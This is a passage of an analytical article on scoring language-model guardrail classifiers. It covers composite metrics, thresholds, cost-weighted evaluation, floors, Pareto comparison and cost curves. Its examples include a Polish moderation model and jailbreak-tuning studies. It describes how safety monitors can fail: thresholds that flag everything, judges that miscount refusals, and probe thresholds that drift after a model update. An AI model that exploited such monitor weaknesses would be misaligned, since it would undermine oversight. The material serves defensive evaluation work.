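Fixed reference scores avoid this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rescaling each benchmark so that a lower reference score maps to 0 and an upper reference score maps to 1, and keeping results that fall outside that range. The developers updated the upper reference as stronger models appeared, and the report warns that aggregates are directly comparable only if they use the same references. For a guardrail model, the score of a constant classifier would be a natural lower reference. The choice of references still affects how much a gain on one part counts relative to a gain on the other, but this weighting doesn't change with each new candidate.

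Recipes can also be compared by their average rank across the two metrics. *What are the best systems?* (2022), a paper on language benchmarks, shows that multiplying one task's scores by a constant can badly distort a ranking based on averages but doesn't affect one based on ranks. But all three recipes here have an average rank of 2. Ranks treat mean pooling's in-distribution lead of 0.0002 over the rare-category recipe as equal to its OOD deficit of 0.05, so they discard the sizes of the gaps, which are the most useful information in the table.

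#### Effective weight inside macro F1

Macro F1 is also a composite, and its five categories don't have equal influence either. Lipton and colleagues give an example with two labels, one that applies to 50% of items and another that applies to 10%. A classifier that assigns both labels to every item has F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, which average 0.42. Making it perfect on the common label raises the average to 0.59, while making it perfect on the rare one instead raises it to 0.83.

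This effect is extreme on Gadzi Język. Always answering "crime" already gets an F1 of 0.98 for that category, so well-tuned models can hardly differ on it. Their differences in macro F1 come almost entirely from the other four categories, which have 96 labels in total.

### How solid the two orders are

Górski and colleagues call the reversed order their paper's sharpest demonstration that in-distribution accuracy and OOD robustness are in tension. The evidence for this tension is weaker than the neat pattern suggests.

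The in-distribution gap between first and last is 0.27 points. Even for plain accuracy, a score of about 95% on 4,522 texts has a margin of error of 0.6 points. The team also used a fixed random seed for training, so the results don't show how much a recipe's score would vary between runs.

The OOD gaps are larger but also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the original recipe's macro F1 runs from 0.493 to 0.797, which includes the scores of both variants. The interval is wide mainly because some categories are tiny. The test with 333 prompts has only three vulgar ones, and missing one of them lowers that category's F1 from a perfect 1 to 0.8 and the macro F1 by 4 points, which is about the gap between the first two recipes.

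The OOD column also favours the original recipe, because the team chose it partly for its results on Gadzi Język. The training data include synthetic prompts written in the style of that set, too. No prompt from the set itself was in the training data, but the set is less unfamiliar to Baszta than its OOD label suggests. (The same check found that 899 of the 900 texts in another Polish benchmark had slipped into training. Baszta's F1 for detecting unsafe text on that benchmark was 0.997, and the team discarded the result.)

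Four other Polish benchmarks give the original recipe some support. It beat the rare-category recipe on three of them, by 0.4 to 5.1 points, and lost by 1.6 points on the fourth. Górski and colleagues treat differences of this size as noise.

Researchers who study other kinds of classifier disagree about whether developers should select on OOD scores at all. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and Lin (2022) found real datasets on which models with better in-distribution performance had worse OOD performance. Developers who choose by in-distribution scores on such datasets miss the best OOD models. Teney, Oh and Lin add that earlier studies could have overlooked this pattern because of the models those studies compared.

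*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), by contrast, finds that a composite does slightly worse than in-distribution accuracy alone. It tests image classifiers on new combinations of familiar attributes, such as shape and colour, and compares three ways of choosing which version of a model to keep during training: in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on one held-out combination (OOD accuracy), and a composite that gives OOD accuracy a tenth as much weight as in-distribution accuracy. On average, the version with the best in-distribution accuracy was 9.3 points below the best achievable test accuracy, and the version with the best OOD accuracy was 10.0 points below. OOD accuracy may have been a poor guide because a single combination is a narrow sample of unfamiliar content. Gadzi Język is also narrow, since crime makes up 97% of it.

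The Baszta results suggest that all three recipes are about equally good in-distribution and that the original is probably the best on Gadzi Język, which is a reason to choose it. Rescaling to 0–1 is a particularly bad idea here because it makes a difference that may be pure noise count as much as a difference of 9 points.

### Two thresholds for one model

The choice of threshold had a much larger effect than the choice of recipe. Górski and colleagues ran the original Baszta at two operating points. For the first, they chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on part of Gadzi Język. For the second, they used half of the in-distribution test set, which includes safe text. The composites are calculated from the published scores:

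| | Tuned on Gadzi Język | Tuned on data with safe text |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution macro F1 | 0.742 | 0.952 |
| OOD macro F1 | 0.700 | 0.496 |
| Safe text flagged | 100% | 5.5% |
| Arithmetic mean of the two F1 scores | 0.721 | 0.724 |
| Harmonic mean of the two F1 scores | 0.720 | 0.652 |
| Minimum of the two F1 scores | 0.700 | 0.496 |
| Harmonic mean including specificity | 0 | 0.727 |

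The first operating point is useless in a product because it flags every safe text. Yet it scores almost 7 points higher than the other on the harmonic mean of the two F1 scores, and 20 points higher on their minimum. The two points are nearly tied on the arithmetic mean, where the first also scores higher if the in-distribution weight is below 49.3%.

The fault begins with the tuning data, Gadzi Język, where almost every prompt is about crime, so flagging everything as crime causes few errors. Tuning on this data lowered the threshold for crime to a probability of 2.5%. It also divided the model's raw crime scores by 4.3 before converting them into probabilities. This correction, called temperature scaling, pulls probabilities towards 50%. A typical safe text has a raw score of about −3.3, which corresponds to a probability of 3.6%. Dividing the score by 4.3 raises the probability to about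 30%, far above the threshold. A text would need a raw score below about −15.8 to avoid the crime label.

Neither F1 score shows how serious this is. The OOD set contains no safe text, so false alarms on safe text can't lower its score. The in-distribution set does contain safe text, but the false alarms mostly affect crime, one of the five categories, and even an F1 of zero there could lower the macro F1 by only 20 points. Lipton and colleagues had warned that macro averages can hide useless thresholds. When they assigned subject terms to medical articles, the thresholds that maximised macro F1 gave several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the articles.

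Because the harmonic mean penalises imbalance, it then ranks the useless operating point, with two similar, mediocre scores, above the usable one, with an excellent score and a poor one. Including specificity as a third component fixes this.

Micro F1 also leads to the right choice in this case. The useless operating point scores 0.541 in-distribution and 0.932 OOD, for a harmonic mean of 0.685, while the usable one scores 0.959 and 0.778, for a harmonic mean of 0.859. Micro F1 pools the decisions, so the false alarms for crime count in full. But this result is partly luck, since a classifier that always answers "crime" beats Bielik Guard on Gadzi Język by micro F1.

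A simpler solution is to measure what the product will do. If it blocks any text that gets at least one label, the category doesn't matter. At the usable operating point, Baszta flagged 90.6% of the Gadzi Język prompts under some category, so its OOD macro F1 of 0.496 is due far more to wrong categories than to missed prompts. Averaging that 90.6% with its 94.5% specificity on in-distribution safe text gives a balanced accuracy of 0.926. The other operating point can't exceed a balanced accuracy of 0.5, even if it catches every harmful prompt.

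The "usable" operating point may still produce too many false positives on unfamiliar text. The 5.5% false-positive rate comes from in-distribution data, and about 5% of the texts in that set also appear in the training data. With the same thresholds, Baszta flagged 36% of the harmless prompts in PolyGuard-PL, a machine-translated benchmark, and 86% of the posts that moderators had left up on a Polish social media site, many of which are profane. Bielik Guard flagged 20% and 23%, respectively.

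### Composite scores as search targets

A developer can also have a program search automatically for the version with the highest score. Any flaw in the score then matters more, because a program that tries many candidates is more likely to pick one that scores well because of the flaw.

O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, used F1 as the target of a search for the best way to merge several guardrail models into one. Merging means combining the models' internal parameters, for example by taking a weighted average. The search works as follows:

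1. The program draws a random weight for each model.
2. It merges the models using those weights.
3. It measures the merged model's F1 on validation data.
4. It updates the odds so that weights that led to a high F1 become more likely, and repeats the process up to 50 times.

Making 50 attempts instead of one raised F1 by 0.07 to 0.86 points, depending on the merging method and the test set. The gains are consistent but small, and O'Neill and colleagues don't give confidence intervals. The search target has no separate term for unfamiliar content or false alarms, so the search doesn't directly select for good performance on either.

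Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, used an explicit composite. The system was a chatbot with four optional safety instructions and a filter with three settings, which makes 48 possible configurations. The search program minimised

score = 0.4 × M + 0.4 × J + 0.1 × B + 0.1 × L,

where M and J are the shares of malware requests and jailbreaks that produced a harmful response, B is the share of harmless requests that did so, and L is the response time. All four are normalised, but the paper doesn't explain how, so the effective weights are unknown.

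This score has no real penalty for over-blocking. B counts harmful responses, although Abdulkadir describes it as a proxy for excessive refusals. A chatbot that instantly refused every request should get an almost perfect score if the classifier judging the responses treats refusals as harmless.

The judge may not treat refusals as safe. The same classifier is both the filter and the judge, which Abdulkadir acknowledges as a source of bias. At one setting, the filter replaces any response with a harm probability of 50% or more with a standard refusal, yet the judge still counted about 90% of jailbreaks as successful. If the judge uses the same 50% cut-off, it must have misclassified those refusals as harmful, probably because its input also includes the user's prompt. The search would then have been minimising the judge's measurement error.

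The search also used only 10 prompts of each type per trial, so one jailbreak prompt could move J by 10 percentage points. Abdulkadir re-tested the best five configurations on 50 prompts of each type, which helps, but the search had probably already used some of them.

Noise makes the winner of any search look better than it is. Lipton and colleagues call this a "winner's curse" for thresholds chosen to maximise F1, and it applies equally to recipes. The confidence interval for Baszta's OOD macro F1 implies a standard error of about 0.08. If a developer tested ten equally good recipes with independent errors that large, the best would score about 12 points above its true level on average. The real inflation would be smaller, because recipes tested on the same prompts tend to make similar errors. A developer can remove the inflation by testing the winner on data not used in the search. Górski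 and colleagues did this only in part, since their four other benchmarks differ from Gadzi Język in task and labels, and they say that an unbiased estimate would need a second, untouched OOD set.

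## Setting the weights, and alternatives to weighting

Abdulkadir picked the weights of the search score by hand and acknowledges that they don't fit any particular product. A developer with a product in mind can instead derive weights from how often each kind of error will happen and how much harm it will do.

### Weights from the cost of errors

The expected cost of a guardrail model is the total harm that its errors are likely to do. It covers misses and false alarms, on both familiar and unfamiliar traffic:

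cost = m_F × n_F × (1 − u) + m_O × n_O × (1 − o) + a × (g_F × f_F + g_O × f_O)

The subscript F stands for familiar messages and O for out-of-distribution ones. For each kind, n is the number of unsafe messages, g is the number of safe messages, m is the penalty for a miss and f is the false-positive rate. The penalty for a false alarm is a. Recall on unsafe messages is u for familiar ones and o for out-of-distribution ones.

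If the guards under comparison have the same false-positive rates, only the misses matter. The cheapest guard is then the one with the highest value of

w × u + (1 − w) × o, where w = (m_F × n_F) / (m_F × n_F + m_O × n_O).

This is the weighted arithmetic mean, which is the right formula when total harm is the sum of the harms from separate errors. Each n is the total traffic times that kind's share of it times the prevalence of unsafe messages within that kind, so the weights depend on traffic share, prevalence and harm per error.

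Suppose a product could use either guard A (u = 0.95, o = 0.40) or guard B (u = 0.75, o = 0.62) from the earlier example. It receives 100,000 messages, of which 900 are unsafe in familiar ways and 100 in unfamiliar ways. The table shows how bad each guard's errors are, counting a missed message of the familiar unsafe kind as one unit.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar misses | 45 | 225 |
| Unfamiliar misses | 60 | 38 |
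| Cost if an unfamiliar miss costs 5 | 345 | 415 |
| Cost if an unfamiliar miss costs 10 | 645 | 605 |
| The same, plus false alarms at 0.1 each | 744 | 803 |

A is the better choice if an unfamiliar miss is five times as bad as a familiar one, and B is better if it is ten times as bad. The corresponding weights on familiar recall are 0.64 and 0.47, which fall on either side of the 0.52 crossover found earlier. In this traffic, the crossover occurs when an unfamiliar miss is 8.2 times as bad as a familiar one.

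The last row adds false alarms on the 99,000 safe messages. A wrongly flags 1% of them (990) and B flags 2% (1,980), which puts A ahead again. B keeps its lead only if a false alarm has a weight below about 0.04, or one twenty-fifth the weight of a familiar miss.

Converting the last row to a score gives weights of 8% for familiar recall, 8% for unfamiliar recall and 84% for specificity. Specificity has most of the weight because there are 99 times as many safe messages as unsafe ones, even though a false alarm is the least serious error. Cutting the false-positive rate by one percentage point saves 99 units, while raising recall by one point saves 9 units on familiar content and 10 on unfamiliar content.

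False alarms on unfamiliar safe messages can also decide the result. Suppose that 1% of the safe messages are in Swahili and that the MOOD monitors are scored with the same penalties for errors. Adding both detectors to the guardrail model lowers the total penalty by about 82 units by catching more unsafe messages, but the extra false alarms on Swahili add about 97. The detectors reduce the total only if less than about 0.8% of safe messages are in Swahili.

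Costs also determine the best threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of cost formula for a single type of traffic. If a model's probabilities are accurate, it should flag a message when the probability of harm exceeds a / (a + m). With the costs above, that threshold is 9% for familiar messages and 1% for unfamiliar ones. A guard with only one threshold can't use both, which is a reason to detect unfamiliar messages even if the score doesn't include novelty detection.

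### Cost ratios inside common scores

A score implies a cost for each type of error even when none is stated. Flores and colleagues show that ranking classifiers by accuracy is the same as ranking them by expected cost when a miss and a false alarm cost the same. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that, at two of the conferences, more than half of the papers used accuracy to evaluate classifiers.

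Balanced accuracy exposes classifiers that give every input the same label, but it also implies a cost ratio between misses and false alarms. It ranks models in the same order as expected cost does when a miss costs (1 − p) / p times as much as a false alarm, where p is the prevalence of unsafe content in the product's traffic. That ratio is 13 at 7% prevalence and 99 at 1%.

AUROC avoids choosing a threshold by averaging over all of them. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, call this incoherent. Averaging over thresholds amounts to averaging over cost ratios, and the mix of ratios depends on how each classifier's scores are distributed. AUROC therefore compares two guardrail models with different score distributions under different costs, although the cost of a miss depends on the product, not the model. Hand made a similar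 objection to the F-measure.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of cost ratios for every classifier. They concede that the choice of distribution is still partly arbitrary, and they recommend reporting the measure for both a distribution that the researcher chooses for the problem and a standard one. Their proposed standard distribution treats the cost ratio implied by balanced accuracy as the most likely.

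Flores and colleagues consider AUROC appropriate when decisions compete for a limited number of places, such as intensive-care beds, and the limit isn't known in advance. A guardrail that sends the most suspicious messages to a small team of reviewers is similar. For a guardrail that judges each message separately, they recommend averaging costs over a plausible range of ratios. Measures that cover every possible ratio, such as the Brier score (the mean squared error of a model's probabilities), give weight to unrealistic ratios.

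### Arguments for and against fixed weights

The main argument for fixed weights is that a buyer can usually deploy only one guardrail model, so they have to make a single choice from the component figures anyway. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that compare countries, says that a composite is easier to interpret than many separate figures. But the resulting ranking suits only buyers whose priorities resemble the publisher's. Publishing the components largely solves this problem, because anyone can then recalculate a linear score with other weights.

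Fixed weights also make it harder for developers to choose a flattering metric. Without them, guard A's developer could advertise the best familiar recall, and guard B's developer could advertise the best plain average. The US standards agency NIST prevented this in its 1999 tests of software that recognises speakers by their voices. Its evaluation plan set the formula for the official score in advance, with a penalty of 10 for a miss, a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and a prevalence of 1%. NIST used the same formula as its primary metric in 2016.

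This works only if the evaluator commits to the formula before seeing the results. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reviews a contest between 11 teams of AI developers. The official winner stayed first only when the scoring settings were close to those chosen, so an organiser who was able to adjust them afterwards could have changed who won.

The third argument is that fixed weights make scores comparable over time. The OECD handbook accepts this for tracking how a set of variables develops, but says that weights should change over time if the aim is to set priorities. NIST has changed its own weights. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) lists updated cost parameters among that year's new features. An evaluator can recalculate old scores with new weights if the component figures are available.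 But recalculation can't make guardrail composites comparable if content that is unfamiliar this year is in next year's training data.

#### Hidden value judgements

Critics of composites object that weights hide value judgements. The handbook describes all weights as "essentially value judgements", even those produced by sophisticated methods, but accepts composites if the process is transparent. An expected-cost formula is transparent in this sense because anyone who disagrees with a weight can identify the cost or traffic figure they dispute.

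Equal weighting is still a judgement. Most composite indicators use it, but the handbook points out that it doesn't mean "no weights" and can disguise the lack of any empirical basis. With 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar unsafe messages, a plain average of the two recalls gives each unfamiliar miss nine times the weight of a familiar one. With the same message counts, MOOD's published average, which puts one-eighth of its weight on familiar harm, would give each unfamiliar miss 63 times the weight.

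*An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators* (Sharpe and Andrews, 2012) describes an index of economic well-being that switched to equal weights after critics said it was biased against sustainability. It concludes that every weighting scheme has advantages and shortcomings. Equal weights are a reasonable default for a public leaderboard with many kinds of user, because they are simple and hard to manipulate, but not for a company that knows something about its own traffic.

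#### The unknown share of unfamiliar traffic

Even a company that knows its costs may not know how much of its unsafe traffic is unfamiliar. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, note that users of image classifiers can set the relative cost of errors on familiar and unfamiliar images, but cannot control the share of unfamiliar images and probably know little about it. Xia and Bouganis found that the comparison between methods changed with both the relative cost and the share.

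Companies can't always measure this share by looking at the messages. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) explain in *CorrectGuard* that privacy policies and contracts can forbid staff to read what users send, and sometimes forbid automated review as well. The operator then sees the guardrail's decisions without knowing which are correct. The share can also change. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* warns that choosing the classifier with the lowest cost assumes that the distributions are precisely known and static.

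For guards A and B, the effect of the share on the choice is large. The table ignores false alarms.

| Unfamiliar share of unsafe messages | B is cheaper if an unfamiliar miss costs more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17.3 familiar misses |
| 10% | 8.2 familiar misses |
| 30% | 2.1 familiar misses |
| 50% | 0.9 familiar misses |

The objection is strongest when the plausible values fall on both sides of the line. A company that puts the share between 5% and 10% and the cost ratio between 2 and 5 can choose A without knowing either figure exactly. If the share could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, the same range of cost ratios no longer determines the choice.

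#### Compensation between unlike failures

In a weighted average, strong results on one test can make up for weak results on another. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks of general ability. The model with the highest equal-weight average ranked 441st of 4,576 on the mathematics benchmark.

They also prove a limit on how strongly any average can correlate with two scores that are negatively correlated with each other. In one group of 188 models, scores on mathematics and on multi-step reasoning had a correlation of −0.64, so no composite with positive weights can have a correlation above 0.42 with both. If recall on familiar and unfamiliar harm had a similarly negative correlation across guardrail models, a composite would be a poor guide to at least one of them.

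It is acceptable for a gain on one score to offset a loss on the other when the harms are comparable. A catches 180 more familiar messages than B and 22 fewer unfamiliar ones, which is a good trade if all of them are insults. If the 22 include instructions for making a weapon, a company may reasonably refuse the trade, however many more familiar messages A catches. The OECD handbook says that neither a linear nor a geometric average is suitable when a gain on one dimension can't make up for a loss on another.

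### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

One alternative is to hold the false-positive rate constant and compare only recall, as MOOD does with its 1% limit. The evaluator then doesn't have to decide how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. To compare guards A and B this way, the evaluator would raise B's threshold until B also flagged 1% of safe messages, which would lower its recall.

The choice of limit still matters. In the example, 1% of the safe messages is 990 false alarms, about as many as all the unsafe messages. More than half of the messages A flags would be harmless. A model also gains no credit under the rule for staying well below the limit, and the evaluator still has to combine recall on familiar harm with recall on unfamiliar harm.

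A guardrail that meets a limit in testing may exceed it in use. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read the main language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the main model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. In the first phase, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests. In the second, which used other kinds of update and a different input format, it at least doubled in two of nine tests and fell by at least half in one.

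In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests, so a developer who monitored only AUROC would not have noticed the increase. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, so an update that raises every score equally pushes harmless prompts over the threshold without changing AUROC.

If guard A's false-positive rate rose to 15.12%, its false alarms alone would produce a loss of about 1,500 units, twice its previous total. Shire and Kim were able to bring the rate back to its target by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts. A published recall at a 1% false-positive rate therefore applies to a particular version of the main model, at least for guardrails that read its activations. A separate guardrail model that reads only text wouldn't drift in this way, although its inputs could still change.

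### Minimum floors

A floor is a minimum score that a model must reach on one part, whatever its other scores. An evaluator can set a floor for each part, discard any model that misses one, and rank the rest by the measure that matters most.

In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) study classifiers that can decline to answer. They argue that penalties for different mistakes are hard to set in practice because they often come in different units. Their alternative requires the classifier to accept at least a given share of familiar inputs and at most a given share of unfamiliar ones, and then minimises errors on the familiar inputs it accepts. It doesn't require knowing how common unfamiliar inputs are.

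Setting limits can favour a model that doesn't rank first on other metrics. In one of their examples with synthetic data, two common metrics ranked three methods in opposite orders. When the methods had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones, the method in the middle of both rankings had the lowest error rate (14.3%, against 15.7% for the next). The third method, which ranked first on one of the metrics, couldn't meet the limits.

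Floors involve judgements too. Suppose an evaluator ranks the eight MOOD monitors compared earlier by average recall, subject to a floor on specificity for Swahili:

| Floor on Swahili specificity | Best monitor | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | Guard + both detectors | 45.7% |
| 85% | Guard + perplexity | 43.1% |
| 90% | Guard + instruction-tuned uncertainty | 41.2% |
| 99% | Guard alone | 38.8% |

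Raising the floor from 85% to 90% changes the winner, because guard plus perplexity has a specificity of 89.1% and no longer qualifies. That 0.9-point shortfall could easily be noise, since the margin of error on a test of 200 conversations would be about 4 points. An evaluator can allow for this by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be above the floor, which also encourages larger test sets.

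Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategies have the same form under costs and under limits, so setting limits still involves a trade-off but leaves the relative weights implicit. Floors are still easier to discuss than weights. A product manager can probably say whether blocking one in ten harmless Swahili conversations is acceptable, but may have no opinion on whether specificity should have a weight of 0.3.

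### Pareto comparison

A Pareto comparison compares models on each part separately, without weights or floors. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every part and better on at least one. The evaluator removes every dominated model, and the buyer chooses among the rest.

This removes five of the nine models in Young's test that have separate accuracies on familiar and new prompts, leaving Qwen3Guard-8B, WildGuard-7B, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B and LlamaGuard-3-1B. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young suggested for buyers who expect new attacks, is removed because LlamaGuard-3-1B is more accurate on both sets.

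WildGuard-7B remains after a Pareto comparison, although no weighted arithmetic mean of the two accuracies ranks it first. A buyer who requires at least 40% accuracy on new prompts, and then wants the highest accuracy on familiar ones, would choose it. Trying every possible weight therefore cannot fully replace a Pareto comparison.

The method has two weaknesses. First, it often leaves several models, and adding more parts to the comparison usually leaves even more. Of the eight MOOD monitors, five survive a comparison on familiar recall, average recall and Swahili specificity. Second, a model can survive because of a difference that may be noise. Some of these five survive because of differences of a few tenths of a point in familiar recall.

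A Pareto comparison also can't eliminate constant classifiers, because a model would need perfect recall to dominate one that flags everything, or perfect specificity to dominate one that flags nothing. The comparison therefore works best after floors have removed constant classifiers. Abdulkadir likewise expects that a real deployment would treat attack success and helpfulness as separate objectives, or optimise one subject to limits on the others.

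### Ranking over a range of weights

An evaluator who uses weights can show how much the ranking depends on them. The OECD handbook recommends recalculating the composite with different plausible weights and reporting each rank along with its range across those weights.

The effect of changing the weights varies greatly between benchmarks. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run online shops, combines business results, reliability and continuity. Its ranking of seven models had the same top four and the same last place under three sets of weights. The published scores suggest that reliability alone would produce almost the same order, so the ranking is stable mainly because the three parts rank the models similarly. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, by contrast, Sha and Zhao found that random weights changed the leader 38% of the time.

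In the AssetOpsBench contest, the rankings under alternative settings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.61 with the official ranking. Kendall correlation compares the order of every pair of teams in two rankings. The 11 teams form 55 pairs, so an average of 0.61 means that about 11 pairs were in the opposite order from the official ranking.

When the weights come from costs, the evaluator can plot each method's cost instead of computing a weighted score. *DATUM* (2026), which presents a system for checking language models' spatial reasoning, does this with the cost of a miss ranging from 1 to 200 times that of a manual review. Its system had the lowest cost of the automated methods except near the bottom of that range.

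Cost curves are a general version of this. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, explains a method that he developed with Chris Drummond for cases where neither prevalence nor costs are known. The two unknowns combine into one number between 0 and 1:

x = (p × m) / (p × m + (1 − p) × a).

The normalised cost of a classifier is x times its miss rate plus (1 − x) times its false-positive rate. At a fixed threshold, plotting this cost against x gives a straight line. Where the lines of two classifiers cross, the classifier with the lower cost changes. If the threshold is adjustable, each setting has its own line, and the classifier's curve follows the lowest line at each value of x, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes.

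Faulkner and colleagues report that, averaged over 13 datasets, Qwen3Guard-8B missed 46% of unsafe items and flagged 7% of safe ones, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B missed 49% and flagged 6%. Granite Guardian 3.1 2B was worse on both measures, so it never has the lowest weighted error. The table gives the option with the lowest weighted error at 1% prevalence, calculated from these figures.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest option |
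|---|---|
| Below 12 | No guardrail |
| 12 to 33 | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B |
| 33 to 200 | Qwen3Guard-8B |
| Above 200 | Block everything |

The boundary at 33 is rough, because it depends on gaps of one and three points between rounded figures. The outer boundaries are more reliable, and ranking the models against each other would not reveal them. If a miss is only five times as bad as a false alarm, none of the three models is worth using in this traffic.

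A range like this is more informative than an average over it. Suppose an unfamiliar miss could count as much as anywhere from 5 to 15 familiar ones, with every value equally likely. The average loss for guard A or B is then its loss at 10. B has the lower average, but A has the lower loss over about a third of the range.

Holte notes that cost curves don't handle changes within a class. A rise in unfamiliar harm is such a change, because it alters the miss rate, which the method treats as fixed. An evaluator can deal with this by drawing a separate line for each share of unfamiliar messages. If all misses count equally, guard A misses 10.5% of unsafe messages when a tenth of them are unfamiliar and 32.5% when half are. Guard B misses 26.3% and 31.5%, so at equal false-positive rates A is better in the first case and B is better in the second.
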